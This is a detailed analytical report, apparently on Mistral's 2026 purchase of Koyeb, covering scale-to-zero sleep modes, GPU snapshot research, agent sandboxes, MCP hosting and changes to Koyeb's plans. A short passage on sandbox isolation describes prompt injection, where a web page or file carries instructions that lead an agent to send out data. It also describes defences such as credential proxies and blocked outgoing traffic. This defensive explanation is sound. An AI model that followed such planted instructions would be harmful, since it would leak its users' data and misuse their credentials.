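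"Tens of thousands of applications" is plausible, given that Koyeb already had about 3,000 in May 2022, but it is a poor measure of the size of the business. Koyeb had a free plan until early 2026, and the count may well include applications that someone tried once and left idle. If there were 20,000 applications and GetLatka's estimate of $2.6 million in annual revenue is about right, the average application brought in $11 a month, enough to pay for about nine hours on an L40S GPU.

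Koyeb's claims about scaling on demand need similar caution. In November 2025 it advertised that its GPU platform could scale an application from zero to hundreds of copies automatically. The software may well do this, but each copy needs at least one physical GPU. Running 300 copies on L40S GPUs would cost a customer $360 an hour, or about $3.2 million a year, which is more than GetLatka's figure for all of Koyeb's revenue. In January 2026 Koyeb said it had just "refilled" its stock of one older GPU, so supplies did run low. Customers could start a few GPUs in moments, but anyone who wanted hundreds at once would have been wise to ask Koyeb first.

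## How idle applications are stopped and woken

The heating firm's chatbot may get no questions between midnight and 6 a.m., but if it keeps running on an L40S, those six hours cost the firm $7.20. Scale-to-zero avoids that cost by stopping an idle application completely and restarting it when a request arrives.

Ordinary autoscaling removes extra copies of a program when traffic falls, but it always leaves at least one running, so the customer always pays for at least one machine. On Koyeb, one setting controls this, the minimum number of copies. Koyeb's command-line reference gives the default as one, so a customer who wants scale-to-zero has to change it to zero. Koyeb released scale-to-zero in December 2024 and suggested keeping the minimum at one for applications that cannot tolerate any delay.

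That delay is the cold start, the time before a stopped application can answer its first request. Koyeb stops applications in two ways, with very different cold starts.

### Deep sleep and light sleep

In deep sleep, Koyeb shuts down the application's virtual machine. When a request arrives, it creates a new virtual machine and starts the program from the beginning, which Koyeb says takes 1 to 5 seconds. Deep sleep works on both CPUs and GPUs.

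In light sleep, Koyeb pauses the virtual machine and saves a snapshot of its state, including the contents of its memory, to disk. On waking, the program continues from where it stopped, without repeating its start-up work. Koyeb puts this cold start at about 200 milliseconds. Light sleep works only on CPUs, so the heating firm could use it for its website but not for a chatbot that runs on an L40S. In December 2024 Koyeb expected to have snapshots "in a couple of weeks". It introduced them eight months later in *Avoid Cold Starts With Scale-to-Zero Light Sleep* (2025).

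In 2024, Koyeb defined the 1 to 5 seconds as the time needed to create a virtual machine, but in 2025 it defined them as the delay until the application is ready to respond. The two are nearly the same for a small web server, but a chatbot that first has to load a 16-gigabyte model takes much longer to become ready. For GPU applications, the figure is therefore believable only under the 2024 definition.

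An idle application can enter light sleep first and then, after a longer delay, deep sleep. According to Koyeb's *Manual Scaling*, if a customer asks for extra copies of an application in light sleep, Koyeb starts them immediately. If the application is in deep sleep, Koyeb waits for the next visitor before starting them. An application in light sleep probably keeps its place on a server, which would also explain why Koyeb planned to charge for light sleep but not for deep sleep.

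According to Koyeb's documentation, an application counts as idle if it goes five minutes with no internet traffic, no open connections and no new deployment. Five minutes is the default, which customers on the Pro plan can extend to 6 hours and those on the larger plans to 12.

The documentation's table of limits gives the longest delay that a Pro customer can set before light sleep as "1080s / 3hr", but 1,080 seconds is 18 minutes, and three hours is 10,800 seconds. The other entries all convert correctly. Koyeb probably meant three hours, because that is half of the Pro plan's 6-hour limit for deep sleep, and the Scale plan's limits of 6 and 12 hours have the same ratio. A Pro customer who wants an application to stay awake for an hour after the last visitor would need to check that Koyeb accepts the setting.

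### How light sleep works

Koyeb detects idle applications with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, restricted programs inside the kernel. According to a 2025 Koyeb engineering post, an eBPF program on every server counts the network packets arriving for each application. A background program, the scaletozero-agent, monitors these counts and starts putting an application to sleep if its count doesn't change for the whole idle period.

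Consul, a monitoring tool, regularly sends each application a health check, a request that tests whether the application still works. Counting these requests would keep every application awake, so a firewall rule marks all packets from Consul, and the eBPF program skips marked packets.

When an application has been idle long enough, the agent sends a request to containerd, the server's container manager, to pause the application and take a snapshot. The request goes through Koyeb's modified version of Kata to Cloud Hypervisor, which stops the virtual machine and writes its state to disk. The agent then marks the application as asleep in a table it shares with the eBPF program.

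Cloud Hypervisor already had a snapshot function, but Koyeb ran into two problems with it. A bug prevented Cloud Hypervisor from reconnecting folders that virtual machines read from the host server after a restore, so Koyeb gave up the folder-sharing feature. The network connection also did not come back when Koyeb followed the documentation, so Koyeb had to change Kata to run a separate command to reconnect it.

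A paused program cannot answer health checks, and Nomad restarts programs that fail them, which would wake every application soon after it fell asleep. To prevent this, the eBPF program diverts a sleeping application's health checks to a small web server inside the agent, which always replies "200 OK", the standard web code for success. A successful check therefore doesn't show that a sleeping application works, and Koyeb might not discover a damaged snapshot until a visitor arrives.

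Any unmarked packet for a sleeping application counts as real traffic. When one arrives, the eBPF program alerts the agent, which has the virtual machine restored from its snapshot and changes the application's table entry back to "running".

Koyeb sends the first packet to the machine while it is still waking up, rather than holding the packet until it is ready. The first attempt gets no answer, so Koyeb relies on TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, to send the packet again.

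### How long a visitor waits

A TCP sender starts a timer when it sends a packet, and resends the packet only if the timer runs out before an acknowledgement arrives. *Computing TCP's Retransmission Timer* (Paxson, Allman and colleagues, 2011) sets the standard value for a new connection at one second, because the sender has not yet measured how long a reply takes. If the virtual machine is ready after 200 milliseconds, it waits another 800 for the second attempt. The visitor's total wait is a little over a second, about five times the advertised figure.

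If the application takes slightly more than a second to wake, it misses the second attempt too. Under the 2011 standard, the timer doubles after each failure, so the third attempt comes three seconds after the first. David Morley changed Linux to space the first few retries one second apart, as Apple's systems have done for years, so the third attempt comes two seconds after the first.

The wait may be shorter on a connection that is already open. The visitor's browser connects to Koyeb's edge server, which stays running, and the unanswered packet comes from another Koyeb machine further along the route. That machine may have kept a connection to the application open since the last visitor. On open connections, Linux can retry after as little as 200 milliseconds by default, according to Google's *A Brief Look at Tuning TCP Retransmission Behaviour*. If the application just misses that retry,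 the next comes 400 milliseconds later, for a total wait of about 0.6 seconds. But after at least five minutes of silence, the connection may well have closed. Koyeb could also have shortened the retry timer on its own machines, though it mentions no such change in its detailed description of the system.

The 200 milliseconds therefore probably measure how long the virtual machine takes to resume. The phrase "Wake VMs in 200ms" in the engineering post's title fits that reading. Koyeb is also inconsistent about the number, giving both "around 200ms" and "sub-200ms" in its August 2025 announcement. There it also describes waking from light sleep as "imperceptible", which is doubtful because people notice a one-second pause on a website. Waking from light sleep is still clearly faster than starting from deep sleep, which can take up to 5 seconds.

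Customers can check part of this themselves, because Koyeb added the wake-up time to each application's logs in October 2025 (*Changelog #99*). But a time recorded on Koyeb's servers may leave out the wait for the retry, so timing a request from a browser would be a better test. Laravel, which hosts web applications, reports that saving and restoring running programs brought a similar improvement, from 10 seconds to under 500 milliseconds.

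Requests that use HTTP/2, a newer version of the web protocol, cannot wake a sleeping application. A WebSocket, the lasting connection that many chat windows use, can wake one but may then close within a few minutes. If the heating firm's chat window used a WebSocket, the first customer after a quiet spell could lose the connection mid-conversation, and the window would have to reconnect.

### What sleeping saves

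Suppose an application is busy 12 times a day, for 10 minutes at a time, at even intervals. After each burst it stays awake for the 5-minute idle period, which Koyeb bills at the full price. It therefore runs for 12 × 15 = 180 minutes a day and costs 12.5% as much as a machine that never stops. For an L40S this is the $108 a month calculated earlier, instead of $864, and a third of the $108 pays for the idle periods.

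Light sleep is free during its public preview, which was still under way in August 2026 according to Koyeb's documentation. Koyeb has announced that it will later charge 15% of the normal price for time in light sleep. The application in this example sleeps for 1,260 minutes a day, which would cost as much as 189 minutes awake. Adding the 180 minutes it is awake brings the total to 369 minutes, or about 25.6% of the always-on price. That is about twice the cost of deep sleep, but the application would start faster each of the 12 times it wakes in a day. DigitalOcean's *How to Configure Scale to Zero in App Platform* lists a 10% charge for sleeping applications, which would bring the total to 21.3%.

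The saving shrinks as the bursts become more frequent:

| 10-minute bursts a day | Share of the day in use | Bill with deep sleep | Bill with light sleep at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.3% | 12.5% | 25.6% |
| 24 | 16.7% | 25% | 36.3% |
| 48 | 33.3% | 50% | 57.5% |
| 96 | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |

At 96 bursts a day, the gap between bursts is only five minutes, so the application never sleeps, although nobody uses it for a third of the day. Short requests can waste even more. One question every five minutes, each taking five seconds to answer, adds up to 24 minutes of work a day but can keep a GPU billed for all 24 hours. An outside monitoring service that loads the page every few minutes would have the same effect, because Koyeb ignores only its own health checks.

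The 25.6% also depends on the customer's plan. On Starter, the cheapest plan, an application must move to deep sleep after at most 65 minutes without traffic. In the example with 12 bursts, each quiet spell lasts 110 minutes, so the application would spend 60 minutes in light sleep and the last 45 in deep sleep. This lowers the bill to 20%, but every burst then begins with the slower start from deep sleep.

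Mistakes in the settings can cancel the saving. In a 2026 thread on Koyeb's forum, *Incorrect billing on GPU that's only been used for a few hours*, a customer had set the minimum to zero but was billed for 419 hours of GPU time. Koyeb's staff found that the service had no idle period stored, so it never went to sleep, although the control panel seemed to show the usual five minutes. Even at $0.50 an hour, Koyeb's lowest listed GPU price, 419 hours would cost about $210. Koyeb gave the customer a coupon and changed its system so that every new service gets an idle period.

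Koyeb can also stop applications too early. Another forum user complained, in *No sleep if shell command running*, that Koyeb considers only traffic and will stop a GPU that is busy training a model if no requests arrive. Such a job needs a minimum of one instance. Koyeb's *Changelog #112*, published ten days after the Mistral announcement, reports a fix for applications that sometimes fell asleep straight after deployment, a basic fault in scale-to-zero when the feature was already more than a year old.

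Stopping an idle application saves little for a single small website, because the cheapest machine Koyeb advertises costs $0.0022 an hour, or about $1.60 for a month of continuous use. Light sleep is worth more to customers with many small programs, such as app.build, which created tens of thousands of containers a day for AI agents. Stopping a single idle machine saves the most when it has a GPU, but light sleep does not work on GPUs.

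### Why GPUs are harder

A snapshot of an ordinary virtual machine contains the machine's memory, which the host server can read. A GPU has its own memory and keeps its own record of the work in progress, and the host's operating system cannot read either. In August 2025, Koyeb said that GPU memory was the main difficulty and that not all hardware supported saving it, but that it was "making steady progress". A year later, its documentation still listed light sleep only for CPUs.

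Without a snapshot, a GPU application has to start from the beginning. The program connects to the GPU, copies the model's weights into GPU memory and prepares the routines for its calculations. It also reserves most of the remaining GPU memory as a cache for conversations. NVIDIA's *Snapshotting GPU Workers* puts a typical cold start at about one minute, including downloading the model. If the heating firm's chatbot has gone into deep sleep, the homeowner in Lyon could therefore wait much longer than 5 seconds for an answer. Koyeb's *Changelog #100*, from October 2025, announces that services on GPUs start twice as fast as before.

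Nvidia presented its own version, Dynamo Snapshot, in May 2026. Dynamo is Nvidia's open-source software for running models on many GPUs. According to Nvidia, Dynamo Snapshot starts a model server once, lets it finish preparing and saves it before it takes any requests. An Nvidia tool first copies the GPU's state into the machine's ordinary memory. CRIU, an open-source program that saves running Linux programs, then writes everything to disk. Restoring the server reverses the two steps, on the same machine or a different one.

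The copy has to be small to load quickly. Nvidia leaves out the model server's conversation cache, which is empty because the server has not handled any requests yet. For a very small model, this cut the copy from about 190 gibibytes to about 6 (a gibibyte is 7% larger than a gigabyte).

CRIU itself was also slow because it read one piece of data at a time. It took 24 seconds to restore its part of the copy for Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, like the heating firm's model. Nvidia cut this to 4.7 seconds by making CRIU read many pieces at once. The same change cut the time for gpt-oss-120b, a much larger OpenAI model, from 119 seconds to 15. In a further prototype, Nvidia stored the weights separately on eight fast disks and loaded them while CRIU restored the rest. The larger model then started in under 5 seconds, 21 times faster than from cold.

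Customers could not yet get that speed. The version Nvidia released in May worked with one GPU and did not include the faster CRIU or the separate loading of weights. In August the documentation still described Dynamo Snapshot as experimental and listed a restored start at about 10 seconds. It described support for several GPUs in one server as "highly experimental", and Nvidia had disabled the combination with separately stored weights. *Foundry* (2026), a paper on faster starts for language models, attributes part of the difficulty with several GPUs to Nvidia's driver, which could not save memory that programs on different GPUs share.

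Koyeb could not simply have installed Dynamo Snapshot either. Nvidia built it for Kubernetes and for containers whose processes are visible to the host, but Koyeb uses Nomad and runs each container inside a microVM, which hides its processes from the host. The model server also has to empty its cache and wait for a signal. A company can arrange that more easily for its own models than for containers that customers upload.

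By September Nvidia had results for eight GPUs working together. Saereesithitipak, Feigin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo*, wanted to restart model servers quickly after a crash, but most of the same steps are needed to wake an idle one. These are their times for the smallest and the largest of four models, using the model server vLLM:

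| Method | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Weights stay in GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal restart, files already cached | 106.4 s | 156.5 s | No |
| Snapshot alone | 40.5 s | 189.7 s | No |
| Snapshot, weights loaded at the same time | 21.9 s | 50.0 s | No |
| Snapshot, weights already on the GPUs | 16.6 s | 25.7 s | Yes |
| Second copy of the server kept ready | 4.6 s | 5.4 s | Yes |

For the largest model, the snapshot alone was slower than a normal restart, because Nvidia's tool copied the GPU memory back one piece at a time. The two fastest methods are of little use for scale-to-zero because they leave up to 124 gibibytes of weights in each GPU's memory, which the provider cannot then rent to anyone else. Methods that free the GPUs completely took 22 to 50 seconds at best, which is too long for someone waiting in a chat window.

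Other researchers got shorter times by saving less. *LooseLeaf* (2026) deals with computational notebooks, documents in which a user runs code one block at a time. It restores only the data the next block needs and is ready after a median of 0.71 seconds. The paper estimates from memory sizes and transfer speeds that a full restore would take 2.50 or 4.38 seconds, depending on the tool. *ModelLess* (2026) pauses a language model and gives the whole GPU to another one. Apart from the time needed to move the weights, this takes about 3 microseconds per token (a word or part of a word) of the interrupted conversations, or 0.03 seconds for 10,000 tokens.

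*PhOSv1* (2026) reduces the GPU memory that sleeping models occupy by letting several share one GPU context, the working state a program needs to use the GPU. Each model normally keeps its own. The method assumes that programs sharing a context can trust each other, so a company running only its own models can use it, but Koyeb cannot because it runs unrelated customers' programs side by side.

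## Isolated environments for code that AI agents write

Suppose the heating firm wants to know which boiler broke down most often last winter. It gives a spreadsheet of repairs to an AI agent, a model that can take actions as well as answer questions. The agent writes a short Python program to count each boiler's repairs. Nobody at the firm has read the program, and it may contain a mistake that deletes files, so the firm would be unwise to run it on the office computer, where the customer records are stored.

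A sandbox is a safer place to run code that an AI agent writes. Koyeb's *Overview* defines one as an isolated, short-lived environment for running and testing code without affecting other systems. It has to protect the server and other customers from the code, and it has to start quickly because the agent can't continue until it is ready. Another program must be able to create the sandbox and send it commands, since no engineer will set up each one by hand. When the work is finished, the sandbox and everything in it should be deleted.

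A firm deploys an ordinary hosted application, such as a chatbot, once and wants it to stay available for months, whereas an agent might create a sandbox and delete it three minutes later. On Koyeb, the technical difference between the two is small. According to the instructions for Koyeb's JavaScript library, deleting a sandbox removes "the underlying service", and a service is Koyeb's ordinary unit of hosting. A Koyeb sandbox therefore seems to be a normal application with a small control program inside. Koyeb made sandboxes a product after noticing that many customers were already building something similar from its hosting functions.

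### Why agents need thousands of sandboxes

Each agent session normally gets its own sandbox, so that one task cannot interfere with another. If 500 programmers each start ten sessions a day, their company needs 5,000 sandboxes a day. Koyeb listed "thousands of applications per day" first among the needs of customers who ran AI-generated code. Demand also comes in bursts. Cloudflare's *Agents have their own computers with Sandboxes GA* (2026) explains that customers often need many sandboxes quickly but do not want to pay for idle ones.

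Reinforcement learning can require many more sandboxes. A model attempts a task repeatedly, each attempt gets a score, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a programming task, the score can come from running the model's code against tests. Every attempt needs a clean copy of the project, because files from an earlier attempt could change the result. One pass through 2,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each, requires 32,000 sandboxes.

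In *We Raised $21M to Give Fortune 100 Cloud for AI Agents*, E2B, an American company that specialises in sandboxes, reports hundreds of millions of sandboxes in total. It says Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and LMArena, which ranks models, run tens of thousands at once. Koyeb also named reinforcement learning as a use for its sandboxes, but the largest customer example it has given is app.build, with tens of thousands of containers a day. Mistral trains its own coding models, so it probably needs such environments whether or not it sells them.

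### One sandbox from creation to deletion

To use a Koyeb sandbox, the heating firm's developer writes a program that runs outside the sandbox and passes messages between it and the model. The program identifies itself with an API token, a secret key that the developer creates in Koyeb's control panel.

The program first creates a sandbox on Koyeb. It can use any container image or the default, which Koyeb's *Default Sandbox Image* describes as Ubuntu Linux with Python, Node.js and other common tools. By default, Koyeb runs the sandbox on a small machine in North America, and its Python library has the same default region. A French firm that wants its repair records to stay in Europe must therefore choose a European location such as Frankfurt.

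Once the sandbox is ready, the controlling program writes the spreadsheet and the agent's script into it, then sends the command to run the script. Koyeb returns what the script printed, any error messages and an exit code, a number that shows whether the command succeeded.

The first attempt may well fail, perhaps because the script looks for a column called "model" and the spreadsheet's column is called "boiler". The controlling program gives the error message to the model, which corrects the script, and the program runs it again in the same sandbox. When the answer arrives, the program deletes the sandbox. For longer jobs, it can start background processes, or open a network port so someone at the firm can view a website the agent has built.

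A sandbox remains if the controlling program crashes before deleting it. In January 2026, Koyeb added automatic deletion, either a set time after the sandbox is created or after a period of inactivity (*Changelog #108*).

As with GPU training, Koyeb's sleep feature could stop a long background job that receives no requests, unless the developer turns the feature off. Deep sleep presumably also loses the files the agent wrote. Light sleep should preserve them, but the JavaScript library offers it only as an experimental option, and deep sleep follows after 65 minutes.

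Koyeb opened the sandboxes as a public preview in November 2025, three months before the Mistral announcement. At first customers could control them only from Python. Koyeb added the JavaScript library less than a month later and command-line control in February (*Changelog #111*). It also extended the sandboxes to every machine type it rented out, from its small "Nano" machines to GPUs (*Changelog #106*). After the announcement, Koyeb's documentation still described the sandboxes as a preview.

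Every paid plan included sandboxes at launch, at prices from $0.0036 an hour. At the lowest price, 10,000 sandboxes that run for ten minutes each cost $6 in total. If an AI model writes 2,000 tokens for each sandbox, its output costs $150 at Mistral's Medium 3.5 price of $7.50 per million output tokens, not counting the text the model reads. A company that sells models can therefore afford to supply basic sandboxes very cheaply.

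Koyeb is less precise about speed. In its launch announcement, it gave cold starts "as low as 250ms" for the platform in general, but promised a new sandbox "in seconds". It later measured a 30% to 50% improvement in how soon new sandboxes and web services were ready, but did not give the times. The 250 milliseconds may well be the time to wake an existing application, so "seconds" is the safer expectation for a new sandbox.

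### What isolation does not cover

Koyeb runs each sandbox in a microVM, as it does every other customer program. If the agent's script deletes every file it can find, it deletes only the files in the sandbox.

The microVM does not protect data that the firm puts inside it. If the repair spreadsheet contains names and addresses, any program in the sandbox can read them and, if the sandbox has internet access, send them elsewhere. This can happen even when the firm and the model's developer mean no harm, because a web page or downloaded file may contain instructions aimed at the model, and the model may follow them. This is known as prompt injection.

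Koyeb tells customers who run a coding agent in a sandbox to supply the agent's API key as an environment variable, which other programs in the sandbox can usually read. Mistral's *Sandbox environment* advises users of its own sandboxes to provide only test credentials or ones with minimal access, and to keep production secrets out.

One remedy is to keep the key outside the sandbox. Cloudflare sends outgoing requests through a proxy that adds the key, so the agent never has it. Docker, whose software runs containers, uses a similar method for Mistral's coding agent on a developer's computer. An agent that has been tricked can still misuse its access during the session, for example by running up charges, but nobody can copy the key and use it later.

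The provider can also cut off the network. *Safely run AI-generated code in Cloud Run sandboxes* (Pei and Block, 2026) explains that Google blocks all outgoing traffic from its sandboxes by default. This prevents a program from sending the spreadsheet to a stranger, but it also prevents the agent from downloading a missing software package. Many customers will probably have to allow some traffic for coding work.

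### MCP servers

Agents also need tools and data from outside the sandbox. If the heating firm wants agents to book appointments, it can write a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a small program with functions such as finding a free slot. MCP is an open standard released by the AI company Anthropic, so the firm doesn't have to write a separate version for every AI application.

The MCP servers that most people had used by early 2025 ran on the user's computer, where the AI application started them. A remote MCP server runs in a data centre and receives requests over the web. Koyeb (2025) published a guide to hosting one in May 2025, soon after the protocol added Streamable HTTP, a new way of carrying messages. The previous method for remote servers relied on long-lived connections, which would have kept a server on Koyeb running for as long as an AI application was connected. With Streamable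 HTTP, each request can be independent, so Koyeb can stop the server between requests or spread the requests over several copies of it.

The example in Koyeb's guide has a single function, which adds two numbers. Koyeb tested it by having Anthropic's Claude add 42 and 42. Koyeb set it to run between zero and five copies. It left out a login check but told readers to add one for real use. Without one, anyone who found the heating firm's booking server could fill the calendar.

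Unikraft's *MCP Servers*, a page from another hosting company, describes agent traffic as "bursty and mostly idle". If the heating firm's server receives 20 short, well-spaced requests a day, Koyeb's five-minute idle period keeps it running for about 100 minutes, or 7% of the day. The saving on one server is as small as for a single website, but it would add up for a provider hosting thousands of MCP servers, as Mistral might do for its corporate customers.

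Koyeb did not need a special product to host MCP servers, since its guide uses the same command to deploy one as for any other web application. Google Cloud's *Build and deploy a remote MCP server on Cloud Run* is a similar tutorial for Google's serverless platform. In February 2026 Koyeb promised to "double down" on MCP hosting, but by then it had built little specifically for MCP.

### Mistral's own sandboxes

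Mistral could run code for agents before it bought Koyeb. Mistral's *Changelog* dates its Agents API to 27 May 2025. With this API, developers can build agents that run Python code on Mistral's side. In December 2025 Mistral released Vibe, a coding agent that developers use from the command line on their own computers.

In late April 2026, about ten weeks after the Koyeb announcement, Mistral offered to run Vibe in the cloud as well. *Remote agents in Vibe* says each coding session has an isolated sandbox, where the agent can edit files and install software while the developer does something else. On 28 May, *Vibe gets to work* (2026) announced that Mistral was also giving the Vibe name to its general assistant and opening a dedicated website for the coding agents, Vibe Code Web. Mistral says sessions on this site run in "a managed cloud sandbox".

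A Vibe session starts with a copy of the developer's code from GitHub. The agent works on the code in a sandbox and sends the result back to GitHub as a proposed change. Mistral deletes the sandbox when the session ends. The sandbox can connect to the internet but doesn't accept connections from it. According to Mistral's *Limits and lifecycle*, a session can last up to 24 hours but ends sooner if it waits three hours for the user's reply. Each paying user can start up to 100 sessions a day. Mistral's *Teleport from CLI to web*, on moving a session from a developer's computer to the cloud, still describes the sandbox service as a public preview.

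Neither Mistral nor Koyeb has said that these sandboxes run on Koyeb's technology. Mistral's two launch announcements and its documentation for Vibe Code Web do not mention Koyeb or any other sandbox supplier.

A tutorial by Koyeb (2026) explains how to run Mistral's coding agent, Vibe, in a Koyeb sandbox. This did not require the acquisition, because the customer creates the sandbox from its own Koyeb account and supplies its own Mistral key. The page is dated 26 December 2026, but Koyeb's *Sandboxes tutorials* gives the correct date, 26 February, nine days after the deal was announced. Koyeb has published similar instructions for Anthropic's and GitHub's coding agents, and its default image includes OpenAI's and Google's as well as Vibe.

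The features of the two products are weak evidence against Mistral having built Vibe Code Web directly on Koyeb Sandboxes. Koyeb's sandboxes accepted any container image from the start and could use GPUs. Vibe Code Web launched with only Mistral's default image, and according to its documentation, projects that need a GPU may fail. If Mistral had built Vibe directly on Koyeb's sandboxes, custom images should have been easy to offer, though Mistral could have left them out to keep the first version simple.

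The timing fits either explanation. Koyeb's engineers were due to join Mistral in March, and Mistral had announced that they would support its sandboxes, so some of them may well have worked on Vibe's. But they would have had at most two months before the April launch, and Mistral already had sandbox technology to build on.

Mistral's list of subprocessors, the outside companies that handle customers' data for it, might show whether Koyeb hosts its sandboxes. Mistral's *Who are your subprocessors, and how can I stay updated on changes?* places this list in the company's online Trust Center. An entry for Koyeb as a sandbox host would be strong evidence of a link, but the lack of one would prove little, because Mistral could be running Koyeb's software on its own servers.

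### How distinctive Koyeb's sandboxes were

Koyeb was entering a market with many competitors. In January 2026 it compared itself with E2B, Daytona, Cloudflare and others (Koyeb, 2026). Its table lists Koyeb's sandboxes as "serverless containers" and E2B's as virtual machines, which understates Koyeb's isolation, since both companies use microVMs. E2B's run on Firecracker, which Koyeb had used earlier, according to *Platforms*, part of an online guide to software for AI agents.

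Superagent's *10 AI Code Sandboxes Compared* collects published start times and warns that providers time different events. Its figures for E2B and Cloudflare appear below, with Koyeb's and Google's own:

| Service | Isolation | Published time | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koyeb | MicroVM | From 250 ms, for the platform in general | Public preview from November 2025 |
| E2B | MicroVM | 150–170 ms to start a new machine, in one customer's case | In commercial use before the Koyeb deal |
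| Cloudflare | Cloudflare's container service | 648 ms median to the first command, with 100 sandboxes in a burst | Early version in June 2025, full release in April 2026 |
| Google | Boundary inside the customer's own Cloud Run instance | 500 ms average to start, run and stop, over 1,000 sandboxes | Public preview from July 2026 |

Koyeb had no obvious lead in speed based on these times, especially as Daytona advertises less than 90 milliseconds from code to execution. The times don't show which service is fastest, because Google's includes running some code and stopping the sandbox, while E2B's covers only the start.

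Google's design also has a narrower purpose, which is to protect an application from code that its own agent writes. The sandboxes share the processor and memory that the customer already rents for the application, and they cost nothing extra. A customer who needs thousands of sandboxes at once still has to rent enough machines to run them.

Some rivals had features that Koyeb lacked or was still testing. E2B's *Sandbox lifecycle* describes sandboxes that can pause and keep their full state indefinitely. Cloudflare charges for processor time only while the processor is working, whereas Koyeb charges for the whole machine while it is running. Cloudflare's pricing suits agents because they spend much of a session waiting for a model to reply. Cloudflare also publishes a capacity limit, which allows a standard plan to run up to 15,000 of its smallest sandboxes at once.

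Koyeb's GPU support was more unusual and would help an agent test software for training or running models. Otherwise, Koyeb's sandboxes were a young product with close substitutes. E2B's software is open source, so Mistral could have installed it on its own servers without buying a company. Mistral would still have needed engineers to run and adapt the software, and the Koyeb deal brought in people who had already built a similar system.

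## Whether Mistral bought a team, a product or a business

Mistral could have installed a rival's open-source sandbox software without buying a company, so it must have wanted something more from Koyeb. Buyers of small software companies usually want the staff, the technology or the business. A buyer that wanted the staff puts them to work on its own projects. One that wanted the technology keeps using and developing the software, under the old name or inside its own products. One that wanted the business keeps serving the existing customers, recruits new ones and keeps the revenue.

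By December 2026, Mistral's actions since the purchase suggested that it had bought Koyeb mainly for the team. Koyeb's old business was still running, but there was little sign of an effort to grow it, and outsiders could not tell whether Mistral's own cloud used Koyeb's software.

### Where the staff went

In the week of signing, the plan was for Koyeb's entire team to work on Mistral Compute. TechCrunch also reported, in an article reposted on a forum as *France's Mistral AI buys startup Koyeb in first acquisition*, that the founders and employees would work under Lacroix, Mistral's chief technology officer. Neither company seems to have announced the founders' roles since, so that plan is the best direct evidence about the staff.

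Koyeb also promised that its platform would "continue to operate without disruption", which is hard to reconcile with a team "fully dedicated" to something else. A platform with servers in ten locations needs someone available to repair it at night. Keeping one person at a desk around the clock would take nearly five people on France's standard 35-hour week. Small companies have engineers take turns on call instead, but that still takes time from the same sixteen people. Koyeb expected the platform to become a "core component" of Mistral Compute, so perhaps it counted work on the old platform as work on Mistral Compute. If not, most of the team probably moved on while a few people kept the platform running.

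Koyeb's small revenue makes that second arrangement plausible. If GetLatka's estimate of $2.6 million a year is about right, Koyeb earned less in a year than Mistral sold in two and a half days at its February rate. Mistral had more valuable work for sixteen infrastructure engineers than protecting that revenue.

### What changed for customers

Koyeb's *Pro and Scale Plans* describes several hosting plans that the company sold before the deal. Starter had no monthly fee and allowed one user and 25 services. Pro cost $29 a month for 10 users and 100 services, and Scale cost $299 for 50 users and 1,000 services. Customers paid extra for computing beyond a small allowance. Everyone could also run one small web service and one small database for free.

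Existing customers, including those on Starter, kept their plans, Koyeb accounts and support channels, and Koyeb continued to invoice them. New customers had to choose Pro or a larger plan, and Koyeb announced that it would soon remove Starter.

The change would have been an irritation for the heating firm, whose chatbot uses $108 of GPU time a month. Its monthly bill would be $107 on Starter, which includes $1 of computing, and $127 on Pro, which has a $29 fee and includes $10 of computing. The change mattered far more to a student with one small website, whose bill would go from nothing to $29 a month.

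In its own list of questions and answers, Koyeb addressed whether it would transfer customers' data to Mistral. It replied "Not immediately" and promised to announce any change, but did not say what would count as a transfer. Once Koyeb's engineers work for Mistral, Mistral staff can presumably reach the servers that hold the heating firm's conversations, even if the data never moves. A customer with sensitive data would have needed to ask who had access to it as well as where it was stored.

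### The end of free sign-ups

The free tier had given Koyeb trouble for years. In October 2022, cryptocurrency miners launched hundreds of deployments at once to mine on the machines that build customers' programs. That December, Koyeb began requiring a payment method from every new user. It later required a card only when it could not automatically confirm that the user was human.

Koyeb discussed its free tier in *Sustaining free compute in a hostile environment*, which its blog index dates to 27 October 2023, six days before the company announced its $7 million funding round. Heroku, an older hosting company, had dropped its free tier a year earlier, and developers were asking whether Koyeb would do the same. Koyeb answered, "yes our free tier will remain free", and invited them to try its "forever-free tier". It expected to afford this by running on bare-metal servers and stopping free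 applications when they were idle.

The 2023 post also explained how Koyeb would benefit from the free tier. Developers would try Koyeb with a hobby project, report any problems with the platform and then recommend it to their employers, who would pay for it.

When Koyeb closed its free tier to new users in February 2026, it gave the reason that "Sustaining a free tier is operationally intensive." This is credible. The servers cost little, since Koyeb's cheapest paid machine in 2023 was $1.61 a month. Ten thousand machines at that price would come to about $16,000 a month, and free applications now sleep after an hour without traffic. But keeping out cryptocurrency miners and fraudsters takes staff, and Koyeb's staff were about to start other work. Letting existing users stay also fits this explanation, because much of the abuse came from people repeatedly opening new accounts.

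The end of Koyeb's free tier suggests that Mistral did not buy the company mainly to grow its business. An owner with that aim would have had good reason to keep the free tier or find another way to attract developers. The evidence is not conclusive, because Heroku had also blamed fraud and abuse when it ended its free tier, and Koyeb might eventually have done the same as an independent company.

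Koyeb then carried out the change only in part. In April 2026, Koyeb's *Pricing Frequently Asked Questions* still listed only a temporary $1 hold on a new user's card, with no charge for a plan. By August, Koyeb had raised the hold to $29 and was charging new users for the rest of the month on Pro. Someone who joined on 16 September would have paid $14.50. But the new text also said that users who didn't need Pro could move down to Starter "at any time", and Koyeb credits users for the unused part of a month.

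The Starter plan was therefore still available six months after Koyeb had promised to remove it soon. Between April and August, Koyeb had added the advice about downgrading, so this was not just an old paragraph left in by mistake. The student could apparently still get a free website by paying for Pro first and then leaving it. That fee would discourage students as well as miners with hundreds of accounts. The same August text still described Koyeb as "committed to providing a forever free tier".

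The sale drew little public reaction from users. Koyeb's forum post about it got four likes and, according to Koyeb's list of announcements, 44 views in its first days. No thread title on the forum between the announcement and 1 April complains about the sale or the free tier. People who only wanted a free account may have gone elsewhere without posting, and those who never joined Koyeb are unlikely to have written on its forum.

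Competitors saw a chance to attract Koyeb's customers. In *5 Awesome Koyeb Alternatives in 2026*, Scholz (2026) described Koyeb's prices as "clearly positioned around more serious infrastructure" and recommended that people with small projects compare other hosts. Jonas Scholz had an interest in saying so because he is a co-founder of Sliplane, which sells such hosting. His description is accurate, though Pro and Scale were already at those prices before the sale.

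### The platform from February to December 2026

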